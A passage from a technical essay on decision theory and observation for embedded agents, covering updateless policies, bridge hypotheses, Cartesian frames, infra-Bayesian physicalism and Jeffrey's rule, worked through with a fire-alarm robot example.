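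He reads his input correctly each time but can't tell where it has arrived, which was also the problem for the two robots with identical registers. Piccione and Rubinstein mention another interpretation, from John Isbell, in which the decision-maker is an organisation that must give the same instructions to agents in different situations. A company that installs one program in many buildings is in this position, and it would naturally judge the program by its total results.

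### Inputs that may be simulated

In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent enters a room with two boxes. One contains \$1,000. The other is transparent and contains either \$1 million or nothing. *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* describes a version in which a perfect predictor has already filled the transparent box only if the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the \$1,000 behind.

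Suppose the agent sees the million. If it updates on this, it can take both boxes and gain an extra \$1,000. But if the predictor is never wrong, an agent with that policy would find the transparent box empty and leave with \$1,000, while an agent that would take only the million gets it. Leaving the \$1,000 is still a far better policy if the predictor errs 1% of the time. If both agents take the \$1,000 whenever the transparent box is empty, the agent that would leave the \$1,000 on seeing the million averages \$990,010, and the agent that would take both boxes averages \$11,000.

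Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both boxes is still the rational choice, because the million is in plain view and taking both is guaranteed to bring \$1,000 more than taking one. He grants that people who irrationally take one box mostly end up rich. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose theory he is criticising, hold that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. The two sides disagree about whether rationality applies to an act, given what the agent has seen, or to the policy behind it. The driver's case supports judging policies more clearly, because he learns nothing between making his plan and carrying it out, whereas the agent in the room learns that the million is there, if it can trust its eyes.

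*Dude, it's like you read my mind* gives a reason to doubt that they can. Aaronson argues there that anyone who could reliably predict this choice would have to run a copy of the chooser. The agent then can't know whether it is the original or the copy. The copy also seems to see a million dollars, but there is no box in front of it. So the input "I see a full box" may reach either the original or the copy, and for the copy its natural reading is false.

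The possibility of being a simulated copy changes the result even for an agent that updates. Suppose the agent cares about the original's winnings and expects the original to take only the million. If the agent is the copy, leaving the \$1,000 means the original gets \$1 million instead of \$1,000, a gain of \$999,000. If it is the original, leaving the \$1,000 costs it \$1,000. It should therefore take only the million if it thinks the probability that it is simulated is above 0.1%. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* concludes that this kind of uncertainty would make causal and evidential decision theory behave updatelessly.

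The conclusion requires more than a suspicion of being simulated. A predictor might use a shortcut that never creates a copy with experiences of a full box, and the agent could then be sure that it is the original. The agent also has to know what the simulator does with the answer. If some simulators reward the opposite choice, those possibilities could cancel the benefit. An updateless agent leaves the \$1,000 in the original problem whether or not the predictor uses a simulation, but it too has to decide how likely each sort of predictor is.

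### What a policy costs

An agent that chooses its policy in advance evaluates that policy using its prior. It can still learn, because its memories are part of its input and it can plan different responses to different histories. But worlds that its history seems to exclude still affect its choice if their outcomes depend on its policy. In counterfactual mugging, suppose the agent is unsure whether the predictor would really have paid on tails. Handing over \$100 on heads is the better policy if the agent's prior probability that the predictor would have paid is above 1%. An agent with a prior of 2% hands over the money, while one with a prior of 0.5% refuses, and neither sees what would have happened on tails.

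Plans for belief depend on the prior in a similar way. The figure of 2/3 was correct because the woman mistook half of all strangers for her friend. If she actually mistakes 90% of them, she is right only about 53% of the time when she thinks she sees her friend, so the plan leaves her overconfident. She is no better off than the agent that conditions on $A^*$ with the wrong error rate.

Comparing every possible policy can also take too much computation. A robot with a ten-bit input has 1,024 possible inputs, so with two available actions it has $2^{1024}$ possible policies, a number with 309 digits. If the outcome on each input doesn't depend on what the robot would do on the others, it can choose the action for each input separately. That takes only 2,048 evaluations, or two if it waits to see which input arrives. Updating therefore saves a lot of computation in the cases where it agrees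 with the best policy. Dai describes his algorithm as a brute-force search only for simplicity, and expects a real agent to do something cleverer.

The agent must also estimate what would follow from each policy, which requires predicting the behaviour of programs that it may not have time to run. Dai assigns this task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and says that the underlying problem, logical uncertainty, is open. McAllister's function $M$ stands for the same unexplained ability. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy said that nobody had fully formalised updateless decision theory. She argued that the problems that motivated updateless decision theory are solved by infra-Bayesianism, a theory she helped to develop for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true world.

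The hardest part for an embedded agent may be identifying which physical events its policy governs. In Dai's examples, the universe is a short program that calls $S$ by name, so the agent can find every call by reading the code. Physical processes in a building have no such labels. Dai says the choice also affects any process that must always give the same output as $S$, but a robot with a failing processor computes $S$ on most inputs and something else on the rest. The agent has to decide whether that robot is running its policy and where in the wiring the robot's input begins. Dai describes translating preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs as a second major open problem. An agent that chose a policy for events in the physical world would need a bridge hypothesis to identify which events are its own inputs and outputs.

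## Models of an agent without an input channel

The laws of physics don't specify which events are an agent's observations, so even an agent that chooses its policy in advance has to work out which events are its inputs. Some researchers conclude that a theory of embedded agents should start from the physical world rather than from "the agent's input", and should treat inputs, if it includes them at all, as something to infer or define.

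Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, calls the problem of learning about a universe from inside it naturalized induction. Solomonoff induction, which AIXI uses to learn, assumes that the environment prints a symbol on each turn and that the agent reads it. Soares points out that a real universe may have nothing corresponding to these turns and observations, and that a theory would have to specify how to locate the agent in its environment. Limiting the method to programs of reasonable size doesn't help. If an agent considers only environments that run for at most $t$ steps between turns, checking them all takes it more than $t$ steps. The universe that computes the agent must therefore also run for more than $t$ steps, so the agent assigns zero probability to its own existence.

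A designer can also be wrong about where a system's inputs are. Soares recounts an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic search to design an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares uses the case to show that a search can meet its target in unintended ways, but it also shows that a system can receive signals through parts that weren't designed as inputs.

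### Bridge hypotheses

The robot's data are words such as "hot", while its theory of the world is about voltages and temperatures. To test the theory against the data, it needs a bridge hypothesis, such as "I receive 'hot' when the register in the kitchen has a high voltage". If the robot can be wrong about this, it should assign probabilities to bridges as well as to physical hypotheses. For a physical hypothesis $h$, a bridge $b$ and a datum $d$,

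$$P(h, b \mid d) \propto P(h)\,P(b \mid h)\,P(d \mid h, b).$$

Suppose the robot gives a 10% probability to a fire in the kitchen. It is 80% confident that its data come from the kitchen register, which holds "hot" 90% of the time if there is a fire and 10% of the time if there isn't. The other 20% goes to a register in the boiler room, which holds "hot" 90% of the time whether or not there is a fire in the kitchen. When the robot receives "hot", its probability of a fire rises to about 28%, compared with 50% if it had been sure of the kitchen register. Its probability that its data come from the boiler room rises from 20% to about 56%. A robot with a fixed rule linking its data to the kitchen could never learn that the rule was wrong.

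A bridge can also allow for misreading, for example "my data match the kitchen register except 5% of the time". The robot still conditions on the datum $d$, so it is certain that its datum is "hot" but uncertain which event in the world produced it. The datum is like a label in Schwarz's robot, which gives the agent no information about the world until the agent's probabilities connect it to something.

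Rob Bensinger's essay *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* argues that this remaining division is hard to avoid. An agent that learns needs one process that produces updates and another that the updates change. Without a bridge between the two, it would collect data without ever using it. Bensinger thinks a physical agent can believe in a single physical world and still find it useful to represent its perceptions separately.

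Bensinger also calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward". One difficulty is how heavily to penalise complicated bridges. If the penalty is too small, the agent could believe that the world is a single motionless stone, with a bridge that lists every datum it has received. If the penalty is too large, the agent will favour worlds whose basic objects look just like its data. Another difficulty is that a bridge that works for one brain may fail once the agent extends its visual system onto new hardware. The only approach he knows that might do without bridges is updateless decision theory, which has no hypotheses to update, but he says he doesn't understand it well enough to judge.

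In the comments on his *Bridge Collapse* (2014), Bensinger argues that an agent needs to know anything useful about the physical conditions its computations depend on, not only what would destroy it. A commenter doubts in reply that the problem is fundamental, arguing that people start out as intuitive dualists and still learn that drugs and injuries affect their thinking, so a sufficiently intelligent agent could learn a model of the world that includes a model of itself. The commenter may be right that an agent could learn all this from an ordinary stream of percepts, but AIXI would still have no hypothesis on which its record of those percepts was wrong.

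### An agent computed by its environment

Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) removes the input channel. It first puts the agent's code and memory inside the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually have. The agent then needs no separate observations, because the environment can write any information directly into it. The paper next removes the outside computer that runs the agent, so the environment computes the agent along with everything else.

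Let $\pi_t$ be the state of the agent's bits at step $t$. The value of a history of such states is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state, $u$ is a utility function, and the weights $\gamma_t$ determine how much each step counts. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among programs up to some maximum length. The formula has no terms for actions or percepts.

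Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses that tape like any other part of its working memory. They also describe a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside it called the "heart" survives. Moving patterns called gliders can come from outside and destroy the heart.

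Suppose each step brings a 1% chance of a deadly glider. A program that never dodges lasts 100 steps on average, and one that dodges nine gliders out of ten lasts 1,000. The second has the higher value, and the calculation doesn't include whether it observed the gliders correctly. The equation gives the same value whether the program fails to dodge a glider because it misread a neighbouring cell or because it moved too slowly.

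This framework leaves the problem of input uncertainty to whoever writes the first program. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that define $\pi_1$, such as the programmers, make genuine choices. Once the program is running, the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear, and $\pi_t$ may be only a window onto part of the environment. They say their framework makes it possible to discuss where an agent ends, but they don't claim it answers the question.

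The programmers also need $\rho$, which must describe how the universe treats the agent's bits. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into it. Soares objects that a theory that begins with $\rho$ explains little about naturalized induction, because $\rho$ already contains the beliefs that such a theory should help us find. Wyeth and Hutter say the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. That criticism is fair if the goal is a theory of how an agent should learn. The model is still useful as a standard for comparing programs, because a program's score doesn't depend on assuming that its inputs are correct.

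### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter make a smaller change to AIXI. Their joint AIXI uses a single universal distribution for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so its own actions affect how much weight it gives each hypothesis. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight. The first gave the agent's latest action a probability of 90% and the percept that followed 50%. The second gave them 30% and 90%. AIXI updates only on the percept, so the first hypothesis's weight falls to 36%. In joint AIXI, which also updates on the action, it rises to 62.5%, because $0.9 \times 0.5$ is greater than $0.3 \times 0.9$.

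This can interfere with learning even in a very simple environment, where each percept just repeats the action before it. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that, for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's distribution gives the whole run of correct percepts a probability that falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI cannot fail in this way because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the correct percepts never falls below that hypothesis's prior weight.

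The result describes a worst case, in which an adversary picks a sequence of actions that no computer program could generate. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter also find that normalising the universal distribution is a partial remedy. Because some of the distribution's programs stop printing, its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If it gives 0.6 to one symbol and 0.2 to the only other, normalising divides both by 0.8, which yields 75% and 25%. With this correction, the distribution's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to random environments, though the question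 is open.

Both versions still condition on an exact record of the history, so what they learn about the copying environment depends on that record. If a fault reversed the stored percept on every tenth step, the agent could learn that percepts differ from actions on those steps, but it would attribute the difference to the environment.

Meulemans and colleagues describe agents whose hypotheses are about whole universes, including the agents themselves. Such an agent can therefore change its beliefs about others when it learns about itself. For instance, an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy can treat its own choice to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents' predictions converge to the true distribution if the true universe is among their hypotheses. To meet this condition, they use a reflective oracle,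 a mathematical device that lets such agents appear in one another's hypotheses.

These agents also seem to take their history as given, because they learn by Bayesian sequence prediction. A universe that contains the agent could in principle also contain the fault that corrupted its record, but to consider that possibility, the agent would need a way to distinguish an event from its record of that event.

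### Observation as an ability

Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames defines observation by what the agent can do, without a separate set of inputs. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of ways the environment could be, and a function that gives the world $a \cdot e$ resulting from option $a$ and environment $e$. An option can be a whole policy, such as "sound the alarm only if it is hot".

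Let $S$ be a set of worlds, such as those in which the register holds "hot". The agent observes $S$ if, for any two of its options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it has an option $a$ that matches $a_0$ when $S$ holds and $a_1$ when it does not. For every environment $e$,

$$a \cdot e = \begin{cases} a_0 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \in S,\\ a_1 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \notin S. \end{cases}$$

Suppose a robot has a register that holds "hot" or "cold", and the robot either sounds an alarm or stays silent, which gives four possible worlds. If its only options are to sound the alarm always or never, it does not observe whether the register holds "hot", because it cannot sound the alarm in one case and stay silent in the other. A robot that can read the register has two more options. The table shows what each option produces, with and without a misreading.

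| Option | "Hot", read correctly | "Cold", read correctly | "Hot", misread | "Cold", misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sound the alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Always stay silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Alarm if it reads "hot" | Alarm | Silent | Silent | Alarm |
| Alarm if it reads "cold" | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | Silent |

If misreadings are impossible, only the first two environments exist. Any two options then have a suitable third, so the robot observes what the register holds. Allowing misreadings adds the environment in which the register holds "hot" but the robot reads "cold". To combine "always" and "never", the robot now needs an option that sounds the alarm in both "hot" environments and stays silent in the "cold" one. No row does this, so the robot no longer observes what the register holds.

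A frame contains no probabilities, so a misreading that occurs once in a billion readings causes the same complete loss as one that occurs every second time. The definition therefore describes only perfect observation, and it doesn't measure how much a robot can learn from a reading that is nearly always correct.

If the description of each world also includes what the robot read, the robot does observe its reading, since all its options depend on it. This is the move from $A$ to $A^*$ again, except that the robot doesn't need to be certain of any proposition, because whether it observes its reading is a fact about its options. The theorist still has to divide the world into agent and environment, and a different division can change what the agent observes.

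The definition also implies that an agent cannot observe something it fully controls. Suppose the robot has an option $a_0$ that prevents $S$ in every environment and an option $a_1$ that ensures $S$ in every environment. The required option $a$ would have to produce a world outside $S$ whenever it produced a world in $S$, and vice versa, which is impossible. So a robot that can overwrite its register with either word cannot observe, in this sense, what the register will hold afterwards. The contradiction has the same form as the one produced by Wolpert's question "will you answer no?", and it arises even if the hardware has no faults.

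### Inputs as arguments of a program

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) try to locate the agent by finding where the universe runs the agent's program. They object to theories with an input channel because the laws of physics favour no observer, so such theories have to add bridge rules that specify which physical events are the agent's inputs. These rules can make a hypothesis much more complicated. An agent that preferred simple hypotheses would initially find it about as plausible that it was a cloud of dust in outer space as that it was a robot.

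Such an agent might also expect the laws of nature to change after an event that is simple to describe in its data, such as every pixel of its camera turning black, when someone may only have thrown a towel over the camera. One reply is that Solomonoff induction would learn the right bridge after a modest number of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners can do much worse, since the time needed to guess a password, for example, grows exponentially with its length.

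In infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent's hypotheses describe physical states and the outputs of computer programs together. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) gives the example of an agent that sees one bit a day. It can have a definite hypothesis about the even-numbered bits while leaving the odd-numbered ones completely open.

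A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then works out which programs the universe runs. The idea is that the universe runs a program if the physical state depends on the program's output. Suppose a lamp is lit 90% of the time if a certain program outputs 1, and 20% of the time if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 20% for a lit lamp and 10% for an unlit one. The probability that the universe is not running the program is therefore at most 30%:

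$$1 - d_{TV} = \min(0.9, 0.2) + \min(0.1, 0.8) = 0.3.$$

Here $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The transform gives only this upper limit, because a closer look at the world might always reveal more effects of the program. The agent must also be uncertain about the program's output. With ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the method fails, implying more or less that every program is always running.

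Let $G$ be the agent's program and $h$ a history of actions and observations. The agent has the input $h$ somewhere if the universe runs $G$ on $h$ there. If a faulty circuit runs a robot's program on "hot" while the register holds "cold", the robot's input is "hot", and the fault is part of the physics that produced that input. The theory puts the boundary where the program starts. It needs no separate bridge rule to find that boundary, but it keeps the traditional fixed sets of possible actions and observations.

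Kosoy and Appel also distinguish real memories from fake ones. A history $h$ is real if the universe also ran $G$ on every earlier part of $h$ and the program chose the actions that $h$ records. Suppose someone switches on a new robot with a forged memory of having sounded an alarm yesterday. The universe never ran its program on yesterday's inputs, so the memory is fake. When the agent compares policies, it considers only their effects at real histories, whereas an updateless agent would also consider their effects at fake ones.

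This rule doesn't give the robot a way to detect a fake memory. The robot runs the same program on the same $h$ either way, so it acts as if the memory were real. Kosoy and Appel accept this because they think learning is impossible unless an agent trusts its memory, and they say it must also be able to trust the computer it uses. They call their definition tentative and have not yet proved guarantees about how well such an agent would learn.

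The theory also requires that an agent's preferences never favour a universe that runs fewer computations, other things being equal. If an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room, having neither must be the worst outcome and having both the best. Destroying the universe is then always the worst possible result, and adding a separate world can never make things worse. People can imagine fates worse than death, and Kosoy says she doesn't know how the theory could represent their preferences. About a year after publishing the theory, she still considered this the strongest objection to it, and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

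## One case worked through under each procedure

A robot looks after a building that has a 20% probability of being on fire. Its heat sensor outputs "hot" 90% of the time if there is a fire and 10% of the time if there isn't. A circuit copies this output into a register, and 5% of the time it writes the wrong word. Shutting the building down costs 65, whether or not there is a fire. If the robot keeps the building running, a fire costs 100. The robot should therefore shut the building down only if the probability of a fire is above 65%. The register now holds "hot".

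### Allowing for the copying circuit

Out of 1,000 occasions of this kind, there is a fire on 200. The sensor outputs "hot" on 260, and there is a fire on 180 of those. If the robot assumes the register contains the sensor's output, it puts the probability of a fire at 180/260, or 69.2%, and shuts down.

But the circuit turns 13 of the 260 "hot" outputs into "cold", and 37 of the 740 "cold" outputs into "hot". The register therefore holds "hot" on 284 occasions, and there is a fire on 172 of them. If the robot conditions on the register's content, it calculates a 60.6% probability of fire (172/284) and keeps the building running.

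Jeffrey's rule gives the same answer if the robot uses the right weight. The sensor really did output "hot" on 247 of the 284 occasions, or 87.0%. The probability of a fire is 69.2% if the sensor's output was "hot" and 2.7% if it was "cold", so the rule gives

$$0.870 \times 0.692 + 0.130 \times 0.027 = 0.606.$$

Virtual evidence takes the circuit's reliability directly. The register is 19 times as likely to hold "hot" if the sensor's output was "hot" (95%) as it is if the output was "cold" (5%), so

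$$\frac{19 \times 0.18 + 1 \times 0.02}{19 \times 0.26 + 1 \times 0.74} = \frac{3.44}{5.68} = 0.606.$$

### Two meanings of "95% reliable"

The weight in Jeffrey's rule should be the probability that the sensor's output was "hot", given that the register holds "hot". The circuit's 95% accuracy is a different probability, that the register holds "hot" given that the sensor's output was "hot". The two would be equal if the sensor output "hot" and "cold" equally often. Here it outputs "cold" almost three times as often, so most copying errors turn "cold" into "hot", and the correct weight is below 95%. If the robot uses 95% anyway, the rule gives 65.9% and the robot shuts down.

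*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) proves that the weights in Jeffrey's rule fit an existing model only if some likelihood produces them by Bayes' theorem. Here, likelihoods of 95% and 5% produce a weight of 87.0%. A robot that always used a weight of 95% instead would expect its belief to rise from 20% to an average of 23.0%, because its belief would move to 65.9% when the register held "hot" and to 6.0% when it held "cold". The robot would therefore be open to a Dutch book.

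The robot could also make the opposite mistake and treat the 87.0% as a measure of the circuit's reliability alone. Virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 87:13 would then give 49.3%, because the robot would have counted the rarity of "hot" outputs twice.

| Procedure | Probability of fire | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Take the register for the sensor | 69.2% | Shut down |
| Condition on the register's content | 60.6% | Keep running |
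| Jeffrey's rule, weight 87.0% | 60.6% | Keep running |
| Jeffrey's rule, weight 95% | 65.9% | Shut down |
| Virtual evidence, ratio 19:1 | 60.6% | Keep running |
| Virtual evidence, ratio 87:13 | 49.3% | Keep running |

The mistake can be much more serious when the prior probability is low. In *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, Jacobs (2018) considers a disease that affects 1% of people, with a test that is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% certain that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule puts the probability of disease at about 12%, and virtual evidence puts it at about 3%. Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct one's beliefs to fit a new state of affairs and virtual evidence to improve them with new information, but admits that this guidance is vague.

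The robot's case suggests a more definite test, which is to ask what the 80% already includes. If the reader has taken into account that positive results are rare, and is still 80% certain, 12% is right. If she means only that her eyes can tell the two results apart 80% of the time, 3% is right. Munk and colleagues make a similar distinction, using Jeffrey's rule when a statement describes how probable each value is, and virtual evidence when it describes how well each value explains the evidence.

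The difference is clearest when the figure is 50%. Treated as a ratio, 50% is 1:1, so the robot's probability of a fire stays at 20%. Jeffrey's rule uses the 50% as a weight and raises that probability to 36%, because the robot had put the probability of a "hot" output at only 26%.

*Partial Markov Categories* (2025) proves that the two rules coincide when the observation is certain, so the distinction matters only for uncertain evidence, and even then it may make little difference. In one of Munk and colleagues' examples, the two rules gave very different results, but in another, where the prior was much wider than the measurement error, the results were indistinguishable. Specialists can mix the rules up. *Evidence or Marginal?* (2026), a paper on a type of artificial neuron, reports that a formula presented as an approximation of one rule is exactly the other.

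### What each policy costs

The robot could instead choose its policy before the register holds anything. If it never shuts down, it loses 100 in each of the 200 fires per 1,000 occasions, for an average loss of 20. If it shuts down whenever the register holds "hot", it loses 65 on each of 284 occasions and 100 in each of the 28 fires it misses, for an average loss of 21.26.

| Policy | Average cost |
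|---|---|
| Never shut down | 20.00 |
| Shut down on "hot", one copy with 5% errors | 21.26 |
| Shut down on "hot", majority of three independent copies | 19.24 |
| Shut down on "hot", perfect copy | 18.90 |

Comparing policies leads to the same conclusion as the probability of 60.6%, that the robot should ignore the alarm. It also shows that a robot that mistakes the register for the sensor loses an average of 1.26 per occasion, about 6% more than one that never shuts down. If the loss from shutting down were less than 60 or more than 70, both robots would do the same thing when the register held "hot".

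Better hardware that takes a majority vote among three copies reduces the copying error to 0.725%. This raises the probability of a fire after "hot" to 67.9%, so shutting down becomes the better policy. Isaacs and Russell describe updating in general as a question of "robot design", in which the designer looks for the combination of available parts that produces the best beliefs. Choosing between one copy and three is a small problem of this kind.

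### A slip after the register

Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the robot's reasoning responds to the wrong word when it reads the register. The word it responds to now differs from the sensor's output if exactly one of the two steps fails, which has a probability of $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95$, or 9.5%. When the robot reasons as if the register held "hot", the warranted probability of a fire is

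$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.824}{0.2 \times 0.824 + 0.8 \times 0.176} = 0.539.$$

A robot whose model stops at the register will still assign a probability of 60.6%. This does no harm here, because that figure and the warranted probability are both below the 65% threshold for shutting down. The robot with three copies assigns 67.9% and shuts down. But if the same slip can occur after the vote, the warranted probability is only 59.5% and the robot's average cost rises to 21.57, so it would do better to ignore the alarm.

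If the designer knows about the slip, the fixed-boundary view and Gallow's rule agree again, both giving 53.9%. They agree whenever the robot knows every error rate and the possible inputs form a partition.

### Unknown error rates

The best action depends on the copying circuit's error rate. If the rate is below about 2.3%, a reading of "hot" means a fire is more than 65% likely, and the robot should shut down. If the robot has probabilities for the possible rates, and the rate doesn't depend on whether there is a fire, it needs only the average rate, weighted by those probabilities, to interpret a single reading. For example, if rates of 0% and 10% are equally likely, the probability of a fire after a "hot" reading is 60.6%, the same as with a known rate of 5%.

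The procedures give different answers if the robot knows only that the rate is between 0% and 10% and plans for the worst case. Before it reads the register, the worst case for shutting down on "hot" is a rate of 10%, with an average cost of 23.62. Never shutting down costs 20 on average at any rate, so the robot plans never to shut down. Once it reads "hot", the worst case for keeping the building running is a rate of 0%, which makes a fire 69.2% likely and gives an expected cost of 69.2. Shutting down costs 65, so the robot abandons its plan and shuts the building down.

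Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain such reversals with two games against a bookmaker who chooses the probabilities. If he chooses before the observation, the original plan is best, but if he chooses afterwards, the robot should reconsider. They also show that the conflict can't arise if the set of probabilities is "rectangular", meaning that any permitted frequency of the observations can be combined with any permitted beliefs after each one. The robot's set isn't rectangular, because one error rate determines both how often the register holds "hot" and how far to trust that reading.

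Evidence that the circuit's error rate was fixed before the reading would therefore favour keeping the plan. If an intruder could look at the register and then choose how the circuit behaved, the case for deciding again after the reading would be stronger. Tests that narrowed the range enough would remove the conflict.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, compare calibration with repeated measurement and other ways to get support from an instrument that may be unreliable. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the circuit is perfect and a 10% chance that it writes words at random. The average error rate is still 5%. If an engineer sends it ten known test signals and it copies them all correctly, it is almost certainly perfect, and the robot should trust "hot" and shut down. A single wrong copy would show that the circuit writes at random,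 so the register would give no evidence about a fire and the probability of one would go back to 20%.

A different problem arises if the circuit's error rate depends on whether there is a fire. If heat makes the circuit fail 30% of the time during a fire, conditioning on the register's content gives 54.1%, but Jeffrey's rule on the sensor's output gives 57.8%, even with the correct weight of 82.8%. Rigidity fails because the register now carries information about the fire beyond what it indicates about the sensor. As in Sabeen's case, a finer partition avoids the error, but the robot can use it only after working out the answer another way. Testing the circuit at different temperatures would show whether the simpler partition is safe.

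### Overlapping reports

The register holds exactly one of two words, whereas *Robust Probability Updating* gives an example in which the possible reports overlap. Someone rolls a fair die and says either that the result is 1, 2, 3 or 4, or that it is 3, 4, 5 or 6. If the result is 3 or 4, he chooses between the two statements at random. Conditioning on the first statement gives each of its four numbers a probability of 1/4 but, as in the Monty Hall problem, ignores how he chooses what to say. Accounting for that choice, 1 and 2 have a probability of 1/3 each after the first statement, and 3 and 4 have 1/6 each.

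Jeffrey's rule doesn't avoid this problem. Grünwald and Halpern show that, in a space that leaves out how the reports arise, the rule gives the right answer only if a generalised form of coarsening at random holds.

If the agent can find out how the speaker chooses his statements, it should condition on the fact that he made this one, as the fixed-boundary view recommends. *Robust Probability Updating* proposes other rules for agents that can't. If the agent misidentifies the reports themselves, its designer can measure how often each state leads to each response. If the measurements meet Isaacs and Russell's two conditions for a partition to serve as evidence, conditionalizing is the best plan. Otherwise, either Gallow's rule or Isaacs and Russell's is better, depending on the measurements.

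Some externalists say that an agent with conclusive evidence should be certain. No measurement would settle the dispute with them, because it is about what counts as rational.

### Duplicated inputs and predictors

Suppose that whenever there is a fire, the building's controller starts a second copy of the robot's program, which reads the same word in the register. Either copy can shut the building down, but the cost is incurred only once. A copy that counts every running copy as a separate case gets 344 cases of "hot" with a fire and 112 without, so it puts the probability of fire at 75.4%. If it compares this with the 65% threshold, it shuts the building down. But shutting down on "hot" still costs 21.26, compared with 20 for never shutting down.

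As with the absent-minded driver, the mistake is counting one outcome twice. If each copy controlled its own building, and each building's outcome counted separately, the higher figure would lead to the right decision. So the agent needs to know whether each copy's choice has its own consequences. If the copies share consequences, comparing policies is safer, though an agent that updates can reach the same answer if it accounts for the sharing.

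A predictor creates a conflict even when there is only one copy of the robot. The calculations above assume that the chance of a fire doesn't depend on the robot's policy. Isaacs and Russell make a similar assumption when they keep the prior probabilities of the states fixed while comparing plans. But suppose an arsonist can tell in advance whether the robot would ignore an alarm, and sets more fires if it would. If this raised the probability of a fire from 20% to 22%, never shutting down would have an expected loss of 22, and shutting down on "hot" would be better, with an expected loss of 21.26.

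A robot with that policy that found "hot" in the register would still calculate a 60.6% probability of a fire and see that keeping the building running was cheaper this time. If it then kept the building running, it would be the kind of robot that attracts the arsonist. Someone could check records from many buildings to see whether fires are more common where robots ignore alarms. If the policy itself caused the difference, an agent that chose its policy in advance would do better on average than one that decided after each reading.

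## Whether gathering more data still helps

The robot that mistook its register for its sensor would have lost less on average if it had never read the register, even though reading it was free. This seems to conflict with the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem, which implies that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average. But the theorem makes assumptions about observation that an embedded agent may not meet.

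### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can either choose an action now or first make an observation that costs it nothing, not even time. The possible results $E_1, E_2, \dots$ form a partition, and $u(a,w)$ is the value of action $a$ in world $w$. Good's theorem is that looking first has at least as high an expected value as choosing now:

$$\sum_i \max_a \sum_{w \in E_i} P(w)\,u(a,w) \;\geq\; \max_a \sum_i \sum_{w \in E_i} P(w)\,u(a,w).$$

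On the left, the agent picks the best action for each result, while on the right it has to use one action for all of them. The left side is therefore at least as great in every cell, and so in total. According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of this result in the 1920s.

In *Externalism and the Value of Information*, Das imagines a chemist who has to store a solution that is equally likely to be acidic or alkaline. If the wrong shelf costs her \$100, choosing without a test costs \$50 on average. Testing with litmus paper first reduces that average to zero.

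The proof uses the partition twice. Each world must belong to exactly one cell, so that the right side counts it once. The agent must also learn $E_i$ whenever it is true, so that the probability of learning $E_i$ is $P(E_i)$. The proof uses conditionalization on the left side, because an agent that has conditionalized on $E_i$ chooses the action with the greatest sum over that cell.

Skyrms adds that the agent must know in advance that it will update and choose correctly. In his counterexample, a captor is about to implant a worm in a prisoner's brain, which will make the prisoner conditionalize on the opposite of whatever result he gets. If the prisoner tested the solution before storing it, he would always put it on the wrong shelf.

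Occasional misreadings do much less damage. If the chemist mistakes the result for its opposite 5% of the time, testing first costs her \$5 on average, still far less than \$50. A misreading can make free information harmful only if the agent trusts its reading too much and this changes what it does.

The theorem assumes that looking doesn't change the facts. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses up the match. The theorem also assumes a standard theory of choice. Under evidential decision theory, an agent may refuse a free look into the closed box in Newcomb's problem, because it expects that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and it regards taking both as evidence that the closed box is empty.

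### A bet on the unmarked clock

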